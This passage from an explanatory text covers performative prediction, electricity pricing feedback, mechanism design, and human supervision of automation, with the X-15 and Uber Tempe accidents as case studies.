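A car's driving style affects one pedestrian at a time, whereas a score, price or forecast can affect thousands of people at once. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast changes the outcome. In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount the reply that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast. A graph of outcome against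 forecast must then meet the line where the two are equal, so at least one public forecast comes true. The argument doesn't show that repeatedly updating the forecast will find it.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that brought the problem into machine learning, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using the model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $z$. Each retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

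$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Whether this process settles depends on three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ is the population's sensitivity. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most $\varepsilon$, measured by how far the data points have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other.
- $\beta$ limits the effect of the data on the loss. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, as a function of $\theta$, by at most $\beta$.
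- $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. The more it curves, the less its minimum moves when the slope changes.

A one-unit change in the model therefore moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, the slope by at most $\varepsilon\beta$ and the next model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the models converge to a single stable point.

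Suppose a lender predicts that $\theta$ per cent of a group of borrowers will default and sets their interest rate accordingly. At the lowest interest rate, 10 per cent would default, but higher interest makes repayment harder, so the actual default rate is $10 + \varepsilon\theta$ per cent. With squared error as the loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, and the threshold for $\varepsilon$ is 1. Each retraining sets the prediction to the latest default rate, $\theta_{k+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\theta_k$.

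If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the lender starts by predicting no defaults, the later predictions are 10%, 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and they converge to 20%. If $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they are 10%, 22%, 36.4%, 53.7%, 74.4% and 99.3%. The formula's values keep growing without limit, but the real default rate cannot exceed 100%. The uncontrolled one-variable system in the discussion of Lyapunov's method was unstable in the same way, with errors that grew by 20% per step.

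Retraining can also go back and forth forever. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 if it is below. For example, drivers might all avoid a main road when the congestion forecast is high, leaving it empty, and all take it when the forecast is low, causing a jam. Retraining then produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and no stable point exists.

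### A stable model may not be the best one

At a stable point, the model is the best fit to the data it produces, so its owner has no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model. A different model might still have a lower loss once people had responded to it, and the model with the lowest such loss is the performative optimum. The owner can check for stability using only the current data, but the optimum is hard to recognise. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the owner would need to know how people would respond to every other model.

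Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the chance of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The stable point is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimum is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If heads stands for default, $X = +1$ for a high-risk group, and $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the two models compare as follows:

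| | Predicted defaults, high-risk group | Actual defaults, high-risk group | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimum exaggerates the risk, which causes more high-risk borrowers to default and more low-risk borrowers to repay. Both groups become easier to predict, and this reduces the prediction error by more than being wrong about the averages increases it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as distinct from learning.

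Steering doesn't always hurt people. In the first loan example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the lowest squared error comes from predicting that nobody will default. The prediction is false, but only 10% of borrowers then default, compared with 20% at the stable point. The borrowers' interests affect neither solution unless someone writes them into the loss.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, but also that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, the mortality score could become very accurate because doctors act on it.

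### Stabilising the loop with few deployments

The condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ requires people to respond weakly and smoothly. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call this assumption "patently false in practice" and avoid it by choosing at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced.

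On the congested road, the forecaster could switch at random between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The first fills the road and the second empties it, so each has a squared error of about 0.26. The best single forecast for these data, 0.5, would have an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.01, and the forecaster has little reason to retrain. This stabilises the choice of model, but in this example the traffic is as unstable as before, because the drivers still all crowd onto the road half the time.

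Farina and Perdomo's main result is that their procedure needs to deploy roughly $d\log(1/\tau)$ models on real people to come within a tolerance $\tau$ of stability, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Earlier randomised methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of $1/\tau$. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, at high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case.

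For a score with 20 parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 140 deployments, ignoring constants. A platform that can release a few dozen models a year would need several years, and people would have to keep responding to each model in the same way throughout. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the bound is far too large to be practical.

#### Evidence from the field

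The best evidence that the weak-response condition fails comes from decisions based on thresholds. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a tiny change in one patient's score can greatly affect the outcome. Farina and Perdomo cite empirical examples from medicine, education and online search, and conclude that the response is discontinuous wherever people act on thresholds.

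That conclusion seems too strong for a large population. If the patients' scores are spread out smoothly, a small change in the model moves only a few of them across the threshold, so the data as a whole change gradually, though perhaps too fast for retraining to settle. The jump matters most when many people share one score or receive the same forecast, as the drivers do. In either case, $\varepsilon$ must bound the response to every possible change of model, and studying one deployed model cannot establish that bound. Perdomo and colleagues tested their method on real initial data but had to model how people would respond.

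A pilot study can also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, show that in the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. Their example uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017, with job centres offering training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more people the centres assign to training, the weaker the guarantee that the model will work for the country as a whole. This result limits what the agency can infer, but doesn't measure how much the risk scores change anyone's prospects.

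### Electricity prices that follow demand

Electricity markets close a similar loop much faster. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, study what happens when households pay the wholesale price and adjust their consumption to it. Every five minutes, the grid operator predicts demand, typically by assuming that it will equal the last interval's, and sets the price at the cost of generating one more unit. If $q(\lambda)$ is demand at price $\lambda$ and $c'(q)$ is that marginal cost, then

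$$\lambda_{t+1} = c'\big(q(\lambda_t)\big).$$

A high price lowers demand, which lowers the next price, which raises demand again. Whether these swings die out depends on elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. The market is stable if consumers' elasticity is less than producers' at every price. If both elasticities are constant and consumers' is larger, the price diverges.

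Suppose generators need a 4% higher price to supply 1% more power, and a 10% price rise reduces household demand by 1%. If the price starts 10% too high, demand is 1% too low, and the next price is about 4% too low. The price after that is 1.6% too high, and the swings soon disappear.

Now suppose that households install smart thermostats, car chargers and batteries that react to the price, so that a 10% price rise reduces demand by 3%. The next price is about 12% too low, then 14% too high, then 17% too low. Each device uses power when it's cheap, as its owner intended, but all the devices respond to the same price at once, which makes that price wrong five minutes later. People who never look at the price help steady it because their demand stays the same. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore expect little trouble while only a small part of the population responds to the price.

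Volatility rises well before the market becomes unstable. Its theoretical bound is proportional to $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the ratio of the elasticities, so increasing $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the bound five times as large. In one simulated day when nearly all demand responded to the price, volatility was about 51 times as high as in the same market without real-time pricing, and in a milder simulation it was 2.3 times as high. Forecasting demand from a weighted average of earlier intervals helped only near the equilibrium or when $r$ was barely above 1.

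The results come from a model of a simplified grid with unlimited transmission lines and generators, and they include no measurements of real households. The model also leaves out uncertain generation. On a grid with a lot of wind power, some responsiveness to prices is useful because consumption can fall when the wind drops. The study therefore does not show that real-time pricing is a bad idea, but a utility that tests it on a few volunteers could easily miss the instability.

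### Changing the rules instead of the machine

One remedy is to constrain the operator's algorithm, for example by moving the price only halfway towards its new value at each step. The unstable market then settles. A price that is 10% too high is followed by one that is 1% too low and then one that is 0.1% too high. In this approximation, the market settles as long as $r$ stays below 3. But the price no longer equals the marginal cost, so someone has to cover the difference. The next price also becomes easier to predict, which gives battery owners a reason to respond more strongly, and that would raise $r$.

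Mechanism design changes people's incentives. It reverses game theory by starting from an acceptable outcome and looking for rules under which self-interested behaviour leads to it.

In the electricity market, for example, households could tell the operator in advance how much power they would buy at each price. Roozbehani and colleagues note that with this information, the operator can find a price that balances supply and demand and maximises the total value to consumers minus the cost of generation. The operator then does not have to guess from the last interval's demand. But this relies on truthful reports. A single household has little to gain from lying because it cannot move the price, but a company that controls 100,000 home batteries might benefit from lying. The designer therefore looks for incentive-compatible rules, under which telling the truth is each participant's best response.

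#### A contract that deters bad products

*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) describes a mechanism by Bates and colleagues for a buyer who tests products when the suppliers know more about the products' quality. Suppose the products are brake sensors, and the test passes 80% of sound designs and 5% of faulty ones. An approved design earns its supplier 100 units. If testing is free, submitting a faulty design earns 5 units on average, so suppliers have a reason to submit one. If 1,000 suppliers do, about 50 faulty designs will pass.

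An entry fee of 5 units removes that profit, and a supplier with a sound design still expects to earn 75. If the design is faulty, each unit of the fee has a 5% chance of returning 20 units, so it returns one unit on average. Statisticians call a test result an e-value if its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. Here, the hypothesis is that the design is faulty. Bates and colleagues proved that contracts of this kind are incentive-compatible exactly when their terms can be written as e-values.

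A rule that the buyer may use only approved sensors constrains only the buyer, whereas the fee gives suppliers a reason not to submit faulty sensors. The fine for drivers who push ahead of an automated car would work similarly. However, a mechanism protects people only from those who respond to its incentives as the designer expects. A supplier who wrongly believes his sensor works will pay the fee, and the faulty design may still be approved. A sound safety filter protects against any human action within the behaviour bound, whatever the reason for it.

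### Jordan's case for an economic view of AI

Jordan, a researcher at Inria Paris and the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that AI researchers focus too much on the intelligence of single machines. He sees emerging AI systems as markets in which people and machines trade services, data and creative work. He thinks a large language model resembles a culture as much as a person, because it combines the contributions of vast numbers of people. If designers leave the social side out of their algorithms, they treat the consequences for society as an afterthought.

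Jordan's most important argument is that collecting more data reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't by itself reveal what other people know privately. The sensor supplier has a reason to hide a defect however many sensors the buyer has tested. Larger models and more data therefore can't replace incentives. He wants designers to combine economics with computer science and statistics from the start, and to treat people's goals as something "to be understood and respected, not designed".

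One of Jordan's examples is United Masters, a music service that links musicians, listeners and brands. He sits on the company's board. When a brand uses a song, the service pays the artist immediately, and other brands can see how audiences react. Jordan reports that the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and he counts it as an AI system that has created jobs. The number of sign-ups is weak evidence for that claim, since it doesn't show how much the musicians earn or what they would have earned elsewhere.

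In another example, a platform sells its users' data to outside buyers. Users may leave because they lose control over their privacy, so the platform adds noise to the data before selling it. More noise attracts users, but buyers pay less. To predict the result, Jordan says, the designer has to specify each party's utility function, a formula for how much that party values each outcome.

#### Are the models of incentives right?

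Such formulas, like a car's new driving policy, are hard to validate because the available data show how people behaved under the old rules. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) found that all existing methods for reaching the performative optimum needed strong assumptions about how people respond. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that large-scale real-time pricing should wait for a deeper understanding of consumers. Jordan concedes that the AI field is improvising, without an equivalent of Maxwell's equations, the laws on which electrical engineers could build.

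This objection is a reason to test a mechanism on a small scale, watch for responses the model did not predict and keep a hard limit in place for when the model is wrong. A designer who sets a fixed constraint and ignores incentives still relies on the behaviour assumption, so the objection does not favour leaving incentives out.

#### Whose welfare counts

Even a correct model of incentives does not determine what the mechanism should achieve. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar dispute about whether developers should use the influence of their predictions to bring about good outcomes or counteract it. Khosrowi, whose work they summarise, finds neither view satisfactory, because the first lets values undermine the credibility of predictions and the second may give up benefits.

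Economists often measure social welfare by adding up what people are willing to pay for the things they get and subtracting the costs. This measure gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose one household would pay $2 for a unit of electricity to heat its pool, while another can afford only 50 cents to run a breathing machine. If only one unit is left, a market that maximises welfare by this measure gives it to the household with the pool.

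An operator can prevent this with a hard constraint that guarantees power to registered medical devices and lets prices allocate the rest. Somebody still has to decide which needs belong on the register, and bids are not enough to decide this because they reflect what people can afford as well as what they need.

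## Operators and supervisors as part of the loop

Several of the systems described so far had a person standing by in case the automation failed. A passenger held the power switch of the vehicle that played Chicken with pedestrians in Lincoln, and staff watched over the hotel trial of the neural insulin controller. The supervision assumption is that such people do what the designer expects. Control engineers have long had good models of a person who steers a machine continuously, and these models put definite limits on the controller. The models are much less useful for a person who does nothing for half an hour and then has to act within two seconds.

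### A pilot as a gain with a delay

Suppose a pilot moves a stick to keep a marker centred on a display. Duane McRuer, an American engineer, and his colleagues found that pilots adjust their technique to the aircraft. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the pattern. If the stick sets the marker's speed, the pilot responds in proportion to the error, after a delay. If the stick sets its acceleration, the pilot also anticipates where the error is heading. Either way, pilot and aircraft together correct the error at a rate proportional to what the error was a moment ago:

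$$\frac{de(t)}{dt} = -\omega_c\, e(t - \tau).$$

This is the crossover model. The crossover frequency $\omega_c$ measures how strongly the loop corrects, and combines the pilot's gain with the aircraft's. The effective delay $\tau$ covers the pilot's reaction time, the lag of nerves and muscles, and delays in the machine. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) points out that the model applies only around the crossover frequency and must be extended for aircraft that are unstable on their own.

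Without the delay, the error would die out however strongly the pilot corrected it. With the delay, there is a limit. At that limit the error swings forever without growing or shrinking, so we can try $e(t) = \cos \omega t$. The equation becomes

$$-\omega \sin \omega t = -\omega_c \cos(\omega t - \omega\tau),$$

which holds at all times if $\omega\tau = \pi/2$ and $\omega = \omega_c$. The limit is therefore

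$$\omega_c = \frac{\pi}{2\tau}.$$

For a delay of 0.3 s, the limit is about 5.2 radians per second, and one full swing takes 1.2 s. By the time the correction for the largest error arrives, the error has already returned to zero, so the correction pushes it to the other side. Above the limit, each swing is larger than the last.

A delay of 0.3 s is fairly long for the pilot alone. MathWorks, whose simulation software includes pilot models, gives 0.1 to 0.2 s as typical. At 0.2 s, the limit rises to 7.9 radians per second. But filters, computers and actuators add more delay.

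Suppose a competent pilot works at 3 radians per second with a delay of 0.3 s, well inside the limit, and a controller then doubles the aircraft's response to the stick. Until the pilot notices and halves her corrections, the loop runs at 6 radians per second and its oscillations grow. This happens even though the pilot has made no mistake, and the controller may have a valid stability proof that covers only the aircraft.

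The loop is harder to analyse when the controller is adaptive, changing its own gains in flight, because the pilot is adapting as well. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) treats a fixed pilot model as unsuitable for evaluating such a controller, so it gives the pilot an adaptive law too and analyses the combined loop with an extension of Lyapunov's method to systems with delays. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) also lets the pilot adapt, but assumes that the pilot's reaction delay is known and constant. That assumption is reasonable for a pilot concentrating on a display, but wrong for a supervisor who may be looking at something else.

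### The X-15 accident of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, sometimes to the edge of space. Its response to the controls changed enormously as the air thinned, so one of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the system was close to instability and began to oscillate, and adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size.

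Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, and engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to design the controller. But NASA also found that the pilot's own commands could reduce the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose above the stable level. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a later reconstruction by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, puts the band that the MH-96 monitored for oscillation at around 0.5 Hz, or about 3 radians per second. Pilots also make corrections at about that rate, so the controller may sometimes have responded to those corrections as if they were an instability.

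#### The flight

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the flight almost second by second. One minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of this equipment because they did not consider it critical to flight. Adams reported two malfunction lights. He then rocked the wings for another experiment and banked further than planned, and the nose began drifting slowly to the right.

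The main attitude display had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. Adams had switched to the precision mode, but his later control movements matched the normal mode. Human factors researchers call this mode confusion, when a person acts correctly for a mode that the machine is not in. Adams also seems to have forgotten to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control of the small attitude-control rockets.

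Ground control told Adams, the X-15's pilot, that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin. He recovered from the spin at about five times the speed of sound, but came out of it in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the aircraft's adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, entered a limit cycle (a self-sustaining oscillation) and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

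#### Would a provably stable controller have saved him?

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two main control surfaces. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the gain began to cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof, compares the aircraft with a reference model, and allows for the limits on how far the control surfaces can move. Under the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed its mission. They conclude that with this controller, all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have been safe. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), their longer article, develops the new controller further.

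The simulation is good evidence against the MH-96, because raising the gain until trouble appears leaves no margin for a sudden fault. But the claim about all 200 flights goes too far. Dydek and colleagues did not have flight recordings from the crash, and chose a fault that the electrical disturbance could have caused. More importantly, their pilot is a standard feedback controller that corrects errors in altitude and speed. It cannot misread a display or forget to disengage something. The simulated aircraft also failed to recover from the spin, whereas Adams recovered using techniques that the modelled controller did not have.

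Barshi and colleagues think that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear, and that Adams could probably have prevented the final oscillation by disengaging the MH-96. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also point to oversights in the interface design. The better controller might have broken this chain of events, but so might a single-mode display or a decision by ground control to abort.

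### Why people make poor backups

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over is likely to be harder than ordinary operation, and they have had less practice because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most investment in training.

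People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault, because a good controller compensates for it until it no longer can. NASA's report on the X-15 counted it as a strength of the adaptive system that pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed. This was an advantage as long as the backup worked, but it also meant that the pilot could be closer to the limit than he knew.

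Trust makes matters worse if it is miscalibrated, meaning that a person relies on the machine more or less than its reliability justifies. Experience corrects excessive trust very slowly. If drivers have to intervene in an automated car on one trip in 1,000, about 90% of them will see no failure in their first 100 trips. Each of these trips is evidence that the car is reliable, so a driver who pays less attention afterwards is learning normally from experience. Safety investigators call this reduced attention automation complacency.

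#### How long a takeover takes

In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself within certain limits and asks the driver to take over when it reaches them. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that the studies' mean take-over times averaged about 2.7 s. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Take-over times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

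A safety guarantee depends more on the spread of takeover times than on the median. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 s for drivers with nothing else to do, but individual times ranged from about 2 s to nearly 26 s. With a reading task, the median rose to 6.1 s. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 m in 4.6 s and about 800 m in 26 s.

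Nobody in that experiment had a reason to hurry, so the slowest times probably overstate the delay in an emergency. But these studies mostly timed when drivers put their hands on the wheel, not when they understood the traffic. If a designer set the warning time equal to the average takeover time, a large share of drivers would not take over in time. The supervision assumption needs a bound on the slowest takeover times, which is hard to find because some drivers take very long.

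### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
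|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

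The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, and without them it could not tell that she was moving steadily across the road. Her velocity belonged in the state, and the program kept deleting it. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the behaviour bound left out a common action. (Herzberg was crossing illegally, and NTSB notes that drugs may have affected her judgement.)

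#### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. Uber said the delay was meant to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently.

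When it ended, 0.2 s before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The designers had not programmed the software to brake fully just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

At the start of that second, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 m from her. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, and the impact energy to about a fifth. Police judged that the tyres could deliver about 9 m/s². With instant braking at that rate, the car would have stopped in just under 21 m, barely missing her. Real brakes take a moment to build up force, but the car could still have hit her at a much lower speed without any action by the operator.

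The car also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that Uber had replaced a useful safety filter with a human operator.

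#### The operator

About 6 s before the impact, the operator began looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about 1 s before the impact and began to steer 0.02 s before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

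The operator had spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads that evening looking down, once for 26.5 s on the same stretch of road. A hazard arising at a random moment therefore had about a one-in-three chance of arising while she looked away. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a reward for her performance a few months earlier.

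About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 s later. She might have been faster in an emergency, but in the crash the design gave her only one second, without an alert, to avert a danger that the software had only just recognised.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, so it could have monitored how its operators behaved. The NTSB lists Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars to a single safety driver less than five months before the crash, and that the unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A second crew member might not have prevented the crash, but removing one made the design depend more heavily on the driver who remained.

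After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can only make a collision less severe. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Most of these changes make the outcome depend less on whether the operator is watching the road.

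### Rules for watching the driver

The Tempe report led to a recommendation that NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, require companies testing automated cars to submit safety self-assessments (NHTSA's reply, 2020). For cars already on sale, regulators have concentrated on whether the car checks that its driver is paying attention.

The European Union's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, requires that, from July 2026, all new cars be able to warn a distracted driver. International rules depend on how much of the driving the car does. UN Regulation 171 covers assisted driving, where the driver remains responsible. The car has to monitor whether she is engaged and escalate its warnings if she is not. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that take over the driving on some roads. If the driver doesn't respond to a prompt to take control, the car normally waits at least ten seconds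 and then stops. Ten seconds would have been enough for many of the slow takeovers in the simulator, and the automatic stop would handle the rest.

In the United States, recalls have played a larger part. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers might not prevent misuse. By April 2024 the agency was investigating whether the remedy had worked, because crashes had continued.

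Driver monitoring should catch a driver who looks at her phone for 26 seconds. It is less suited to detecting a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. A camera measures the direction of her gaze and a sensor in the wheel measures her grip, and she can keep both readings in range without paying attention. Some drivers will also look away more often once they expect the car to remind them.

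### Designing for the person who has to judge

Monitoring is meant to adapt the supervisor to the machine, but designers can also make the machine easier to supervise. The safety filters described earlier make supervision harder, because a filter that intervenes as late as possible gives an observer almost no sign of whether it will act. At 10 m/s, the car at the crossing can wait until the last 10 m to brake. A supervisor who needs one second to react has to decide at 20 m, when a car that has detected the pedestrian behaves the same as one that has not. She must either intervene, perhaps needlessly, or risk that the car will not brake.

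#### Learning what a supervisor considers dangerous

McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, models the supervisor as doing a rough version of the reachability calculation in her head. Her beliefs about how sharply the robot can turn and how much room an obstacle needs determine which states she regards as safe. She intervenes, with some random variation, when she thinks the robot is leaving that set of states. A supervisor who underestimates the robot's turning ability expects it to turn away from an obstacle earlier.

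The computer prepares a library of safe sets for different turning rates and obstacle sizes, then picks the one that best fits when a particular supervisor intervened. Because every candidate comes from the same kind of calculation, a few interventions are enough to choose between them.

McPherson tested this with simulated vehicles that travelled back and forth across a screen. Each vehicle detected and avoided any given obstacle with a probability of 80%. The supervisor had to remove the obstacles that a vehicle had missed, and could only infer this from how it moved. The vehicles used one of three safe sets:

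- the standard set, calculated from the vehicle's true abilities;
- a set learned from that supervisor's earlier interventions;
- a conservative set, calculated as if the obstacles were larger.

Supervisors made significantly fewer false alarms with the learned set ($p < 0.05$) and the conservative set ($p < 0.01$) than with the standard set. The learned and conservative sets did not differ significantly. In the data collected beforehand, 397 interventions occurred at states that were safe under the standard set, compared with 115 under the conservative set.

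The study is good evidence that a robot that turns away earlier is easier to supervise, but not that it needs to learn each person's expectations, because a fixed, larger margin did at least as well. Personalisation may still be worthwhile, since the learned sets differed between people. Three resembled the standard set, three resembled the conservative one, and five favoured earlier, more gradual turns than either. The study measured false alarms in a screen task with nothing at stake, but on a road a missed obstacle is the more serious error.

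A learned set can also be unsafe. If the supervisor believes that the robot can turn more sharply than it can, her safe set includes states from which a collision is unavoidable. The engineer then has to keep the robot inside the true safe set as well. The overlap of two control-invariant sets is not always control invariant, so the engineer has to check the overlap separately.

#### Interventions that people can anticipate

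McPherson also chooses movements to give an observer enough evidence, before she has to decide, to reject the hypothesis that the robot is heading for danger. In one simulated example, a robot on a path optimised this way was clearly moving towards its destination in a third of the time it took on an ordinary efficient path. Such paths require some extra effort or distance.

At the crossing, a car can do the same by braking early at a gentle 2 m/s². A supervisor who sees no braking then has 1.5 s to step in. Pedestrians may learn to exploit early braking, but it lets both them and the supervisor see that the car will stop. Because 1.5 s is less than the average takeover time, this approach suits a supervisor who is already watching closely.

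#### Sharing the controls

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same system at once, which keeps the person involved and may help them stay vigilant. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes a framework in which automation "nudges" the system into configurations that people find easier to control. For example, a car could leave a larger gap before handing over control, to give a driver who reacts slowly more time.

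A simple form of shared control takes a weighted average of the person's and the machine's inputs. Suppose a pilot's corrections push the crossover frequency to 6 radians per second, above the stability limit of 5.2 for a delay of 0.3 s. If the machine gives her stick half its usual weight, the frequency falls to 3 and the oscillation dies out, as long as the machine's own share adds no instability. But McRuer found that pilots adjust to what they are controlling. A pilot who notices that the aircraft responds weakly is likely to move the stick further, which raises the frequency again. Shared control therefore needs a model of how the person will adapt to it, or at least a display that shows her how much authority she has.

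### Improving the human fallback or removing it

Better automation can make a supervised system less safe. Suppose a car gets into danger ten times per million miles and its supervisor rescues it 90% of the time, leaving one crash. A new version gets into danger only four times, but the supervisor has become less attentive and rescues it only 70% of the time, leaving 1.2 crashes. Once the car gets into danger less than once per million miles, it is safer than the original even if the supervisor is asleep. The most dangerous stage is in between, when the automation works well enough that supervisors pay less attention but still needs them to intervene.

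This is a reason to skip the middle stage and build cars that never need a person to take over within seconds. Waymo's crash record with nobody at the wheel shows this can work on some city streets. Removing the driver also keeps engineers from using the driver as an excuse. Uber's engineers would have found it harder to justify delaying braking for a second if they had been unable to count on an operator.

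The argument for keeping people in the loop is that they can handle situations designers did not foresee. McPherson notes that airliners still carry two pilots after decades of experience with autopilots. Adams recovered from a spin that the simulated controller could not. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recognises that people both cause and prevent harm. Accident reports record the harm people cause far more reliably than the harm they prevent, since a driver who corrects a car's mistake seldom appears in the statistics. Any comparison based on accidents alone will therefore be biased against the human fallback.

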